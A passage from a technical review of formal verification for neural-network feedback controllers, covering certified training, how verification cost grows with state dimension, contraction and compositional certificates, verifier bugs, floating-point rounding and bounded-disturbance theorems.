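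Their own controllers show that counterexample training can reach much larger regions if it starts well. On the cart-pole, the mean region had a volume of 306, about 330 times that of the CT-BaB region. But the formal check took 21 hours, while checking the CT-BaB controller took 68 seconds, or 2.7 seconds with the exported boxes. The comparison is loose because one proof is for continuous time and the other for discrete time, and because CT-BaB's box has a volume of only 16, so it could not contain a region of 306. The results still suggest that a designer may have to choose between a larger region and an easier proof.

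### Making verification easier without the verifier

Some milder methods tighten the bounds without using the verifier in training. The simplest is Yang and colleagues' penalty on the absolute values of the weights. In the example with the cancelling neurons, it would shrink c as certified training does. But it acts on all weights alike, including those the controller needs, regardless of where in B the bounds are loose. The two quadrotor networks that took 1.1 and 8.9 hours had been trained with this penalty, so it was not enough for them.

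A designer can also build limits on steepness into the network itself, as *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) does. The paper also derives bounds on the network's curvature, which make the error shrink with the square of the box's width, as linear bounds do. Branch-and-bound can therefore discard larger boxes, though each box takes slightly more computation.

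Ledesma Martin and Pauli's PLNet also has built-in limits, but their benefit depends on the verifier. PLNet's squared output makes the problem for a mixed-integer solver quadratic instead of linear, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that this generally takes longer to solve.

The other option is to leave training alone and improve the verifier. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, make use of bounds that earlier verifiers threw away. In the earlier worked example, the linear bound on the interval from 0.5 to 1 was

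F(x) ≤ −0.135x + 0.10125.

This bound was too high at x = 0.5, so the interval failed. But the right-hand side is zero or less from x = 0.75 upwards, so the bound had already proved the upper half of the interval. Clipping removes that half and continues with the interval from 0.5 to 0.75, which passes. In more dimensions, the verifier shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all the states where the linear bound is positive, and a short formula gives its new sides.

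On some benchmarks, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%. For a cart-pole and two versions of the planar quadrotor, Zhou and colleagues report that the verifier timed out without clipping but completed the proof with it. An improvement like this can be applied to an existing controller, whereas certified training has to start before the weights are fixed.

### What remains of the case for separation

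The logical argument for separating verification from training still holds, and Shi and colleagues rely on it. A loss of zero on most boxes proves nothing about the rest, so their guarantee comes from running alpha-beta-CROWN after training. They warn that this final check may fail, and suggest training for longer if it does.

The practical claim that training can ignore the verifier until the end is less well supported. It is reasonable for systems with two to four variables and modest regions, where the check takes seconds or minutes with either method. For the planar quadrotor, the total times are similar, and the choice depends on how much the larger region matters and how often the verifier has to run. For the lidar quadrotor, the one published comparison clearly favours training on the verifier's bounds.

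Certified training also makes the network somewhat less independent of the verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark with a quadrotor controller and Lyapunov function trained by CT-BaB, in which a small ReLU network replaces the plant's equations. The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN proposed the benchmark, and their verifier may find it easier than others do to verify a network trained on bounds like its own. For the lidar quadrotor, an outsider with only the weights and the plant model would need more than 12 hours to run the check. To repeat the proof in 0.8 hours, they would also need the 20 million boxes.

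A designer can try counterexample training first, because it takes only minutes. If gradient search then finds no violations but the verifier still returns "unknown" after hours of splitting, loose bounds are the likely cause, and certified training is worth the extra training time.

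## How the cost grows with the number of state variables

Certified training reduces the number of boxes a verifier has to examine, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Cutting each side of the region of interest into ten pieces gives 10ⁿ boxes for n state variables. That is 100 boxes for the pendulum, 10,000 for the cart-pole, a million for the planar quadrotor and a trillion for the three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables.

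The required box width depends on the margin. The error of linear bounds shrinks with the square of a box's width, so a condition with a hundredth of the margin needs boxes a tenth as wide. If the boxes must be narrower along every side, their number rises by another factor of 10ⁿ for n state variables. Branch-and-bound avoids the full grid by splitting only the boxes that fail, but halving a failed box along every dimension still produces 2ⁿ pieces, or 4 with two state variables, 256 with eight and 4,096 with 12.

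A fixed number of boxes gives a coarser grid in higher dimensions, as the starting grids that Shi and colleagues use for CT-BaB show. For the pendulum, 58,080 boxes divide each side into about 241 pieces. For the planar quadrotor, 46,336 boxes give about six pieces per side, and for the lidar version with eight variables, 44,032 boxes give fewer than four.

### Boxes examined in the final checks

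The table gives the number of boxes that alpha-beta-CROWN examined after each CT-BaB training run, along with the number that training had already produced.

| System | State variables | Boxes at the end of training | Boxes examined in the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 68,686 | 12 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 2,286,676 | 14,196 |
| Path tracking, higher steering limit | 2 | 596,100 | 60,079 |
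| Path tracking, lower steering limit | 2 | 1,325,095 | 78,144 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3,795,905 | 17,940 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 3,411,802 | 134,187 |
| Vertical-takeoff aircraft | 6 | 18,977,973 | 40,603,447 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 29,015,573 | 154,390,951 |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 20,448,758 | 2,745,392,253 |

The count of 12 evidently excludes the 68,686 boxes carried over from training, nearly all of which passed without further splitting. So the last column measures only the work left after training.

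The number of boxes also depends on factors other than the number of state variables. The first two pendulums have the same plant and the same box and differ only in the motor's limit, yet one needed about 1,200 times as many boxes as the other. The cart-pole has twice as many variables as either path-tracking system but needed fewer boxes. Its own box is small, with every coordinate between −1 and 1. Still, every system with six or more variables needed at least tens of millions of boxes, even though these networks were trained with CT-BaB to be easy to verify.

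For the lidar quadrotor, the verifier checked 2.7 billion boxes in 0.8 hours, or nearly a million per second. At a million boxes per second, checking a full grid for 12 variables would take 12 days with ten pieces per side and about 130 years with 20. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only low-dimensional systems and that verification may fail when the dimension is too large. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, which also uses branch-and-bound on graphics processors, likewise concludes that formal verification can become intractable as variables are added.

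### Splitting neurons instead of states

The number of neurons does not have to grow with the number of state variables. The planar quadrotor's controller has at most two layers of eight neurons, so its neurons have at most 65,536 sign patterns. Each of its two commands can be at the lower limit, at the upper limit or in between, which multiplies the maximum number of patterns by nine, to about 590,000. That is far fewer than the 154 million boxes in the table.

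However, even with every sign fixed, the condition is still nonlinear, because the plant contains the sine and cosine of the tilt multiplied by the commands, and V is quadratic. Only narrower ranges for the states can reduce the error from these terms. Alpha-beta-CROWN usually splits on neurons, but Shi and colleagues follow the earlier practice of splitting on states because their systems have few state variables. They suggest that splitting on neurons during training might help with larger systems.

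*Hyperlyve* (Paré, 2026) uses the neurons to decide where to cut the state space. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the states at which a neuron's input is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. These hyperplanes divide the state space into cells, and the network is linear in each cell. If such a network represents V, the gradient of V is constant within a cell, so the decrease condition there involves only a fixed weighted sum of the plant's equations. The method is sound and complete for neural Lyapunov candidates of this form and applies to any smooth plant. A later paper, also called *Hyperlyve* (2026), addresses deep ReLU networks.

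With m neurons and n state variables, the number of cells is at most

1 + m + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of m. For 30 neurons, this compares with a grid as follows.

| State variables | Boxes, ten pieces per side | Cells, 30 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 466 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 31,931 |
| 6 | 1 million | 768,212 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 194 million |

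The cells are more numerous at first, but their number grows more slowly and can never exceed 2³⁰, about a billion. This advantage depends on the network being small. With 100 neurons and 12 variables, the limit on the number of cells is above 10¹⁵, a thousand times the size of the grid.

### From seconds to hours in continuous time

In their 2025 work on two-stage training, Li and colleagues verified the same continuous-time controllers with dReal and with a version of alpha-beta-CROWN that they had extended to handle gradients.

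| System | State variables | dReal | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 10.9 h | 3.9 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 6.0 min | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 24.7 min | 3.6 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 28.5 min | 3.9 s |
| Path tracking, higher steering limit | 2 | 1.9 min | 3.8 s |
| Path tracking, lower steering limit | 2 | 2.4 min | 3.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no answer | 21.2 h |
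| Planar quadrotor, invariance of one set only | 6 | none reported | 58.2 h |

Alpha-beta-CROWN was far faster on the two-variable systems, but its own running time rose from under four seconds with two variables to 21 hours with four, about 20,000 times as long. With six variables, verifying even the very thin shell described earlier took more than two days.

The networks and boxes also differ between these systems, so the number of variables cannot explain the whole increase. Li and colleagues put much of the difficulty down to the form of the condition. In discrete time, the verifier feeds the next state into V, so the controller and V are chained together. In continuous time, it has to bound

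(∂V/∂x₁) f₁(x) + … + (∂V/∂xₙ) fₙ(x),

a sum of products in which both factors vary with the state.

Linear bounds on a product are loose when both factors have wide ranges. In the earlier example of two numbers between 1 and 2, the upper bound overshot the product by 0.25 at the centre. If each of the n products overshoots by that much, the total overshoot is 0.5 with two variables, 1.5 with six and 3 with 12. Halving both ranges cuts each overshoot to a quarter, but doing so may require halving the box in every direction, which explains the factor of 2ⁿ.

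The gradient of V contains more products, because the chain rule multiplies the slopes of successive layers. Those slopes are also hard to bound tightly. The slope of a sigmoid with output s is s(1 − s). For an input between −1 and 1, s lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and so does 1 − s. Multiplying the two ranges gives a slope between 0.07 and 0.53, but the true range is 0.20 to 0.25, because s and 1 − s cannot both be large or both be small.

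Li and colleagues removed this loss by bounding the slope directly. The slope is a bell-shaped function of the input, which tangents and chords can enclose, as they do for the sine. This tightens the bounds on each slope but does not address the products of V's gradient and the plant dynamics.

### Three grades of evidence

Because formal verification becomes so slow, Li and colleagues rank the three tests they ran on the cart-pole by strength of evidence, with formal verification first, gradient search second and sampled trajectories third. A region that passes formal verification would also pass the other two tests, except possibly in the small excluded set around the target. The weaker tests are easier to apply in high dimensions, and as the number of state variables rises, the whole claimed region passed only weaker tests.

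| System | State variables | Mean volume of claimed region | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, double integrator, pendulum, path tracking | 2 | 58 to 2,947 | Proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 306 | Proof |
| Vertical-takeoff aircraft | 6 | 19,100 | Gradient search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 43,100 | Gradient search |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6.64 million | Gradient search |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | 1.17 billion | Sampled trajectories |

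The very large regions for six and 12 variables have therefore been tested but not proved. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues report a region more than 150,000 times larger than the previous best, CT-BaB's, which Shi and colleagues proved in full. The two groups also used different boxes. The published box for CT-BaB has a volume of about 5,400, so no proof inside it could certify even a thousandth of the region Li and colleagues claim. The box Li and colleagues used had grown during training to a volume of about 4 billion, with tilts of up to 12 radians, nearly two full turns.

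Sampling also measures small sets poorly in a box that large. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues list the volume of the excluded set around the target as zero because none of 50 million random states fell in it. If the samples covered the whole final box, each represents a volume of about 85. They could have missed an excluded set with a volume of 250, which is several times the volume of the entire region that CT-BaB certifies for this plant.

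The trajectory test has a similar weakness. The earlier limit of about three failures per million starting states is the same in any dimension. But with two variables, a cube that fills three millionths of a box is 0.17% as wide as the box, while with six variables it is 12% as wide and with 12 it is 35%. In high dimensions, a very small share of the starting states can therefore include large deviations from the target.

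Statistical methods can handle many more state variables if a user accepts statistical evidence. *SCORE* (2026) explores the state space with a randomised gradient search and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, to certify a region of attraction. The method ran to completion on a system with 500 state variables. In the same comparison, sum-of-squares programming reached its limit at 20 variables, and neural methods with SMT solvers failed beyond two. The two-variable limit is not universal, since Hu and colleagues used dReal on the Lorenz system, which has three. The certificate from *SCORE* is statistical, so there may still be a violation that the search missed.

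### Branch-and-bound for feedback loops

Another way to save work is to prove a property over only a limited number of steps. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verify reach-avoid properties, which require every trajectory from a given starting set to reach a goal set within T steps without entering an unsafe set on the way. Their program, CLIPPER, has to follow only the states these trajectories can visit, instead of covering a whole region of interest.

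CLIPPER joins T copies of the closed loop into one computation graph, so that bounds at a late step can still depend on the starting state. It encloses each plant function between values L(p) and U(p) at the points p of a grid, with straight-line interpolation in between. Alpha-beta-CROWN's method of propagation needs a single linear bound over a box, and for any slope a,

a · x + min over p of ( L(p) − a · p )

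is a valid lower bound. The difference between the interpolated L and a linear function is smallest at a grid point, so checking the grid points is enough. The upper bound works in the same way, and CLIPPER tunes both slopes by gradient descent.

When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split on a neuron, on the starting state or on the state at any intermediate step. It uses gradients to estimate which split would tighten the final bound most. With the number of pieces fixed at 96, splitting on intermediate states as well as the starting state reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 on one benchmark and 1.7 on another.

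The tests used 12 problems from the 2025 ARCH-COMP verification competition. In four of them the property was false, so the programs only computed the set of reachable states. CLIPPER proved six of the remaining eight, more than any of the five programs it was compared with. It took 3.5 seconds to prove the property for a six-variable attitude controller over 30 steps. It also computed the reachable states of a 12-variable airplane in 14.6 seconds, but that was one of the four problems with a false property. On a 12-variable quadrotor over 50 steps, CLIPPER was inconclusive, as were the other programs that could accept the problem. It also failed on a spacecraft-docking problem with only four variables.

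None of these results establishes stability, because the proof stops at step T. A Lyapunov proof could cover the later steps. If the goal set lies inside a region certified by that proof for the same closed loop, every trajectory that reaches the goal will converge. The Lyapunov check would then need to cover only a small region around the target, and CLIPPER would verify the approach to it.

### Contraction certificates

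A closed loop is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially. The distance d between them usually depends on a matrix M(x), called a metric, which can weigh directions differently at each state. Contraction at rate c means that

d(x(t), y(t)) ≤ e^(−ct) d(x(0), y(0)).

If one of the trajectories stays at the equilibrium, the other converges to it. Contraction also suits a drone that must follow a moving target, where a Lyapunov function around one fixed state is not enough.

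The condition to check at each state is

M J + JᵀM + (rate of change of M along the motion) + 2cM ⪯ 0,

where J is the matrix of slopes of the closed loop, and ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Over a box of states, a verifier can bound every entry of the matrix and then try to show that all matrices within those bounds pass.

*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) replaces each off-diagonal entry with the largest absolute value it can take and each diagonal entry with its upper bound. If the resulting matrix has no positive eigenvalue, the whole box passes. Davydov used this test to train a pendulum controller on 256 boxes and proved contraction for angles up to 160 degrees and velocities up to 5.33 radians per second.

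This test is quick but becomes stricter as variables are added. Take the n-by-n matrix whose entries are all −t, for some positive t. It has no positive eigenvalue, but after the replacement its largest eigenvalue is t(n − 2), so it passes with two variables but fails by 8t with ten. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives this example and uses an exact test instead. Checking every combination of extreme entries would take 2^(n²) matrices, or more than 10³⁰ with ten variables. A 1994 theorem by Jiří Rohn shows that 2ⁿ of them are enough, or 1,024 with ten variables.

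They also rewrite the condition so that the same variable appears fewer times. In a one-variable example, interval bounds on the usual form run from −5.75 to 1.5, which is too loose to prove contraction. An equivalent form that adds terms before multiplying them gives bounds from −5 to 0, which proves contraction.

With these two changes, Harapanahalli and colleagues trained and certified a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in 644 seconds. The region allows positions up to 10 metres from the origin along each axis, velocities up to 5 metres per second, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees and yaw up to 90. They divided it into 100 boxes by cutting the ranges of roll and pitch into ten pieces each and leaving the other eight variables whole. Cutting all ten ranges this way would have made 10 billion boxes. They could leave the eight variables whole partly because position, velocity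 and yaw do not enter the plant's nonlinear terms.

Training itself produces the certificate, since a loss of zero on all the boxes means that the condition holds everywhere in the region. However, the certificate does not prove that trajectories stay in the region, and the method does not limit the commands. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave both problems to future work. In their simulations, some trajectories left the region, although the controller brought them back.

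The bound on the distance applies only if a tube around the reference trajectory fits inside the region. In the simplest version of this guarantee, the starting state's distance from the reference must be at most 1/√50, or about one seventh, of the distance from the reference to the nearest side of the region. Even for a quadrotor that hovers with no tilt, the nearest sides are the roll and pitch limits, at 0.39 radians, so the guarantee covers starts only up to 0.056 from the reference, for example 5.6 centimetres away with every other variable matching the reference. A more careful calculation could extend this, but convergence is not certified from every start in the region where the matrix condition holds.

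### Certificates composed from subsystems

When a large system consists of many small ones, a verifier can check them separately. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for string stability, the property that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one member of a group to the next. Without string stability, a slight change of speed at the front of a platoon of vehicles can turn into stop-and-go traffic further back.

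Each member i has its own function Vᵢ, which must satisfy

Vᵢ(next state) ≤ Σ γᵢⱼ Vⱼ(state of j) + ψ |dᵢ|.

The sum runs over the member itself and its neighbours, dᵢ is the disturbance acting on it, and ψ is a constant. The weights γᵢⱼ must add up to at most 1 − ε for each member. Let W be the largest of all the Vᵢ. Replacing every Vⱼ on the right by W gives

next W ≤ (1 − ε) W + ψ × (largest disturbance).

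W shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step, apart from a term for the disturbance, and this bound does not depend on the number of members. Without disturbances, W goes to zero and every member converges to its target. The theorem assumes that each member's state stays within its operating region.

A platoon of 50 vehicles has 100 state variables, the spacing and speed of each vehicle. If every vehicle responds only to the one in front, each check involves two vehicles and therefore four state variables, however long the platoon is. Vehicles with the same dynamics and the same pattern of neighbours can also share a certificate, so the verifier needs to check only one of them. The table gives total times for training and verification, with a limit of four hours.

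| System | Members | Whole system | Shared certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle platoon | 10 | 1,773 s | 1,108 s |
| Vehicle platoon | 50 | timed out | 1,108 s |
| Drone formation | 6 | timed out | 1,200 s |
| Drone formation | 20 | timed out | 1,210 s |
| Microgrid inverters | 10 | timed out | 920 s |
| Microgrid inverters | 50 | timed out | 1,051 s |

With shared certificates, verification time hardly depends on the number of members, because the verifier solves almost the same small problems each time. An existing certificate remains valid when new members join if the old ones do not react to them, as when vehicles join the back of a platoon. In one such test, reusing the old controllers cut verification time from 236 to 61 seconds.

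The method needs weak links between the parts, since the weights for each member must add up to less than 1. The 12 variables of a single quadrotor are hard to separate this way because its tilt determines how thrust affects all three velocities. The drone formation avoids this problem because its model is simpler. Each drone has only a position and a velocity, and the controller commands its acceleration directly.

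## What the proof assumes about software, arithmetic and the plant

A "verified" answer applies to the real machine only if the verifier's code is correct, the deployed controller computes the function that the verifier analysed, and the plant behaves like its model.

### A correct proof about the wrong states

Wu and colleagues' check of the planar vertical-takeoff aircraft (PVTOL) shows how the software can fail. Their code skipped every state with at least one coordinate below 0.1 in absolute value, which left out about 47% of the box.

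The skipped states matter more than this share suggests, because a trajectory must pass through them on its way to the target unless all six coordinates fall below 0.1 at the same step. The check therefore missed part of almost every trajectory it was supposed to cover. Yang and colleagues could reproduce the published results only with the faulty code.

The solver may have worked correctly, but the problem it was given was wrong, as it is when a proof succeeds for a controller that misses its intended equilibrium. Adding up volumes would have exposed the error, since the box has a volume of 64 and the code examined states with a total volume of about 34.

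A stronger safeguard is to prove that the code for splitting boxes is correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) do this for a verifier called VERAPAK. They use Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, to prove that the engine terminates and is structurally correct. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that VERAPAK uses to verify or falsify each piece, and it could not show that the original box was wrong.

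### Benchmarks with planted counterexamples

Competitions between verifiers catch false proofs mainly when another program produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no program finds one. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every instance of a benchmark that no participant could falsify. These proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

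Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, recount this case and propose testing verifiers on networks with known counterexamples. They choose a random input near a training example and train the network to misclassify it, but only by a small margin, because a large one would make the input easy to find. They also train the network to resist gradient-based attacks everywhere else. They then discard any planted counterexample that a stronger attack can find. A verifier that returns "verified" on a remaining instance must have a bug.

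The benchmark contains 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, and it exposed bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. It also includes ordinary instances so that developers cannot assume every property is false, but every instance in the version for *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) had a counterexample.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* also includes 100 networks that encode logical formulas, half with a solution and half without, so the correct answer is known for both kinds. Across the main track, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 instances with one incorrect result, and NeuralSAT solved 2,637 with 94 incorrect results. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108 with no recorded errors.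 These error counts include missing counterexamples as well as false answers.

These records provide little evidence about closed loops. *SoundnessBench* covers only classifiers. The 2026 competition has 80 Lyapunov instances and 12 on safety certificates for control systems, but neither set has planted counterexamples. The Lyapunov instances also replace the quadrotor's equations with a ReLU network, so they do not test how a verifier bounds a sine function.

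A designer can test the verifier on a particular loop by using a known counterexample. Suppose gradient search has found a state with V = 1.3 at which V fails to decrease. If the designer turns off the verifier's own counterexample search and sets ρ to 1.5, the verifier must not return "verified". This test would have caught the PVTOL error if the known bad state had been among the skipped states.

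### Certificates that another program can check

Testing a verifier can reveal bugs but cannot show that a particular proof is free of them. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), proving a whole verifier correct is typically infeasible. Instead, the verifier can write out a proof of each answer for a smaller, trusted program to check.

For linear constraints, the proof can be a short list of multipliers. Take the loop g(x) = 0.9x with V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.05, on the interval from 0.5 to 1. The violation is −0.05x, so a counterexample would have to satisfy

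0.05x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ −0.5.

Multiplying the first inequality by 20 and the second by 1, then adding them, gives 0 ≤ −0.5. This is impossible, so there is no counterexample. Finding the multipliers 20 and 1 may require a complicated solver, but a checker that is given them only has to do two multiplications and an addition.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) builds certificates of this kind from fractions, which a checker can process in exact arithmetic. The method covers only piecewise-linear constraints, so for the pendulum's sine, the checker would also need a proof that the verifier's straight-line bounds enclose the curve.

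*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a similar two-part proof for simplified networks. One part proves the property for the simplified network, and the other proves that the simplification allows every output of the original. Earlier proof-producing programs did not support such simplifications.

Certificates can also be very large. The final check of the lidar quadrotor examined 2.7 billion boxes, so a certificate with even 100 bytes per box would take up about 270 gigabytes.

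The solver dReal already records proofs, but the 2026 competition treats mandatory proofs from faster verifiers as a longer-term goal. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) connects results about networks to proofs about whole systems, but it too leaves checking network proofs to future work. It also omits existing control benchmarks that need nonlinear specifications.

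None of these certificates would have prevented the PVTOL error, because a checker given the same wrong region would accept a correct proof about it. To catch the error, the checker would have to build the region directly from the published statement.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Lyapunov's theorem is about real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it subtracts the large numbers first. Double precision gives 1 in either order. The deployed controller may therefore compute a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

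Szász and colleagues show that differences in arithmetic can greatly change a network's behaviour. They altered an image classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. The same network classified about 98% of test images correctly in some computing environments and almost none in others. The result could depend on the software library, the processor and the number of images processed at once.

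Each of the ten verifier configurations tested missed at least two of the hidden behaviours. These included verifiers based on mixed-integer programming and on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, the two methods used in most of the controller proofs discussed here. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still use rounded arithmetic.

For a controller without such a hidden behaviour, the decrease margin gives good protection. Take the pendulum near its target, with the linear controller and quadratic V used earlier, and suppose that rounding changes the torque by at most one millionth of a newton-metre. The next velocity then changes by at most 1.33 millionths, and √V by at most 1.07 millionths. With κ = 0.1,

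√V(next x) ≤ 0.949 √V(x) + 0.00000107.

Applying this inequality repeatedly brings √V down to about 0.00002, which places the pendulum within about 0.00004 of the target. This is only practical stability, since rounding may prevent exact convergence, but the difference is too small for an engineer to notice.

The margin cannot cover an arbitrary change in the command. If a hidden behaviour turned a torque of 6 newton-metres into −6, the next velocity would be wrong by 16 radians per second. A designer who trained the network mainly has to consider ordinary rounding, but someone who got the weights from a stranger may also have to consider sabotage.

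According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if the deployment is deterministic and the verifier follows its exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. This is hard to arrange for a large network on a graphics processor, but realistic for a controller with 32 neurons on a simple processor.

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. The 2026 competition accepts a counterexample as proof of a violation only if it violates the property with zero tolerance when run in the reference program. A counterexample that misses by at most 0.0001 still earns full points but cannot refute another verifier's proof. For the loop with F(x) = −0.09x², the condition is true, yet every state within 0.033 of zero comes within 0.0001 of violating it.

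### What happens between the steps

The pendulum's discrete-time proof covers one state every 0.05 seconds, and even at those moments the model only approximates the real pendulum. For a rod at rest, the model's first step leaves the angle unchanged, whatever the torque. A real rod near the top would turn by about 0.19 radians, or 11 degrees, during that step if the motor applied 6 newton-metres. With the small torque command from the earlier example, which started at a tilt of 0.1 radians, the error in the angle is only about 0.004 radians.

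A model that predicted every sampled state exactly would still leave out the motion between samples. Suppose the state makes a full turn around the target during each step while its distance from the target shrinks by 10%. The sampled states satisfy g(x) = 0.9x and seem to head straight for the target, but halfway through the first step from (1, 0), the state is at about (−0.95, 0). It would hit a wall at −0.5 on the first axis, even though the stability proof is correct.

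Convergence itself usually carries over to the time between samples. For the pendulum with its linear controller, if |θ| and |ω| are both at most r at a sample and the motor holds its torque until the next one, a bound on how fast the state can grow under the physical equations shows that neither exceeds about 10.3r in between. This bound is crude, but it goes to zero with r, so the pendulum cannot keep making large swings between samples, provided that the samples of the physical pendulum converge.

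A continuous-time proof covers every instant, but it assumes the controller updates its command continuously. A computer that holds each command for 0.05 seconds violates this assumption. To apply either kind of proof to a digital controller, a designer needs a bound on the difference between the model and the physical motion.

### A theorem for bounded disturbances

One way to include such a difference is to add a disturbance w to the model, so that the next state is g(x, w). The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a theorem for this case. It measures the size of a disturbance by a function ψ(w) and assumes that ψ(w) ≤ ν at every step. The verifier must prove that, for every x in B with V(x) ≤ ρ and every allowed w,

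V(g(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) + ψ(w), and g(x, w) lies in B.

If also

ν / κ ≤ ρ,

then every trajectory that starts in the part of B where V ≤ ρ stays there. The reason is that V at the next state is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν, which is no more than ρ exactly when ν ≤ κρ. In other words, the disturbance may add no more to V than the guaranteed decrease removes at the edge of the region. Repeating the inequality also gives

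V(xₜ) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ V(x₀) + ν/κ,

so trajectories approach the set where V ≤ ν/κ, though not necessarily the target.

For example, let g(x, w) = 0.9x + w, V(x) = x², κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, and let B be the interval from −1 to 1. The inequality holds for every x if ψ(w) = 10w². The theorem then gives the following results.

| Largest disturbance | ν | ν/κ | What follows for starts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
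| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | The state stays in the region and approaches the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.25 | The state stays in the region and approaches the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 1 | The state stays in the region |
| 0.11 | 0.121 | 1.21 | The theorem does not apply, and the state can move from 1 to 1.01 |

Here the theorem gives the exact limit, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 holds the state at 1. A different κ would lower the limit. With κ = 0.05, for example, the smallest valid ψ is about 6.8w², and the theorem covers disturbances only up to 0.086.

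The allowance can be small. For the pendulum with its quadratic V and tilts up to 0.15 radians, a similar calculation gives an allowance of about 0.007 newton-metres of unexpected torque, roughly 1% of the largest torque gravity can exert. Each disturbance variable also adds a dimension to the verifier's box. If each side is split into ten pieces, adding one unknown torque increases the pendulum's grid from 100 boxes to 1,000.

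Some errors in a model grow with the motion, such as the error caused by a rod that is heavier than stated. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* describes the uncertain part of the model by quadratic inequalities between its inputs and outputs. Alpha-beta-CROWN then checks that neither the uncertain part nor a bounded disturbance can push the state out of the certified set. The check excludes a tiny region around the origin.

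### Certificates for models learned from data

A designer who does not know the plant's equations can estimate them from measurements. Hu and colleagues assume that the rate of change of the state has the form

A Z(x, u),

where Z is a known list of functions and A is an unknown matrix of numbers. For the pendulum's acceleration, the list could be sin θ, ω and u, with unknown coefficients of 19.62, −2.67 and 26.67.

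Exact measurements determine A completely if no function in the list is a linear combination of the others over the whole data set. Recordings of the linear controller at small tilts would nearly fail this requirement, because u in those recordings is almost exactly −1.977 sin θ − 0.976 ω. It would then be hard to separate the effect of the motor from gravity and friction. A few recordings with different commands would solve the problem.

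Under these assumptions, the identified model is the true plant, so a Lyapunov proof for the model also holds for the plant. The list may contain unnecessary functions, whose coefficients come out as zero, but it must include every function needed to describe the plant. If the hinge had a kind of friction missing from the list, the proof would not apply to the real pendulum.

When the measurements contain errors, many matrices may fit them, so Hu and colleagues require the stability conditions to hold for every model consistent with the data. If a torque of 1 newton-metre on an upright rod at rest produces a measured acceleration of 26.67, with an error of up to 0.5, the proof must cover every motor coefficient from 26.17 to 27.17. The guarantee applies to the real plant only if the stated limit on the measurement error is correct.

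The guarantee is weaker when the proof models the plant with a neural network that only approximates it. The quadrotor benchmark in the 2026 competition uses such a network, so a successful check proves stability conditions for the network. To extend the result to the quadrotor, someone would have to bound the network's error at every state and include that bound in the proof. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier method that does this with Lipschitz constants.

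### Explicit assumptions compared with testing

Defenders of formal proof can reply that every method of checking a controller makes assumptions, and that a proof at least makes them explicit. This reply is strong against simulation. A simulation normally uses the same plant model, so it has the same errors in mass, friction and time step. It also runs on software that may contain bugs, and it covers only the states that someone chose to simulate. The explicit claim in the PVTOL paper also made it possible to find the error, because Yang and colleagues could compare the stated region with the code.

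The reply is weaker when the proof is compared with tests on the physical machine. Running a real pendulum tests the motor, the sensor, the rounding and the delay between measurement and command all at once, along with effects nobody thought to list. A proof's list of assumptions includes only those its writers noticed. Before Yang and colleagues examined the code, no list would have included the assumption that the program computes the maximum correctly.

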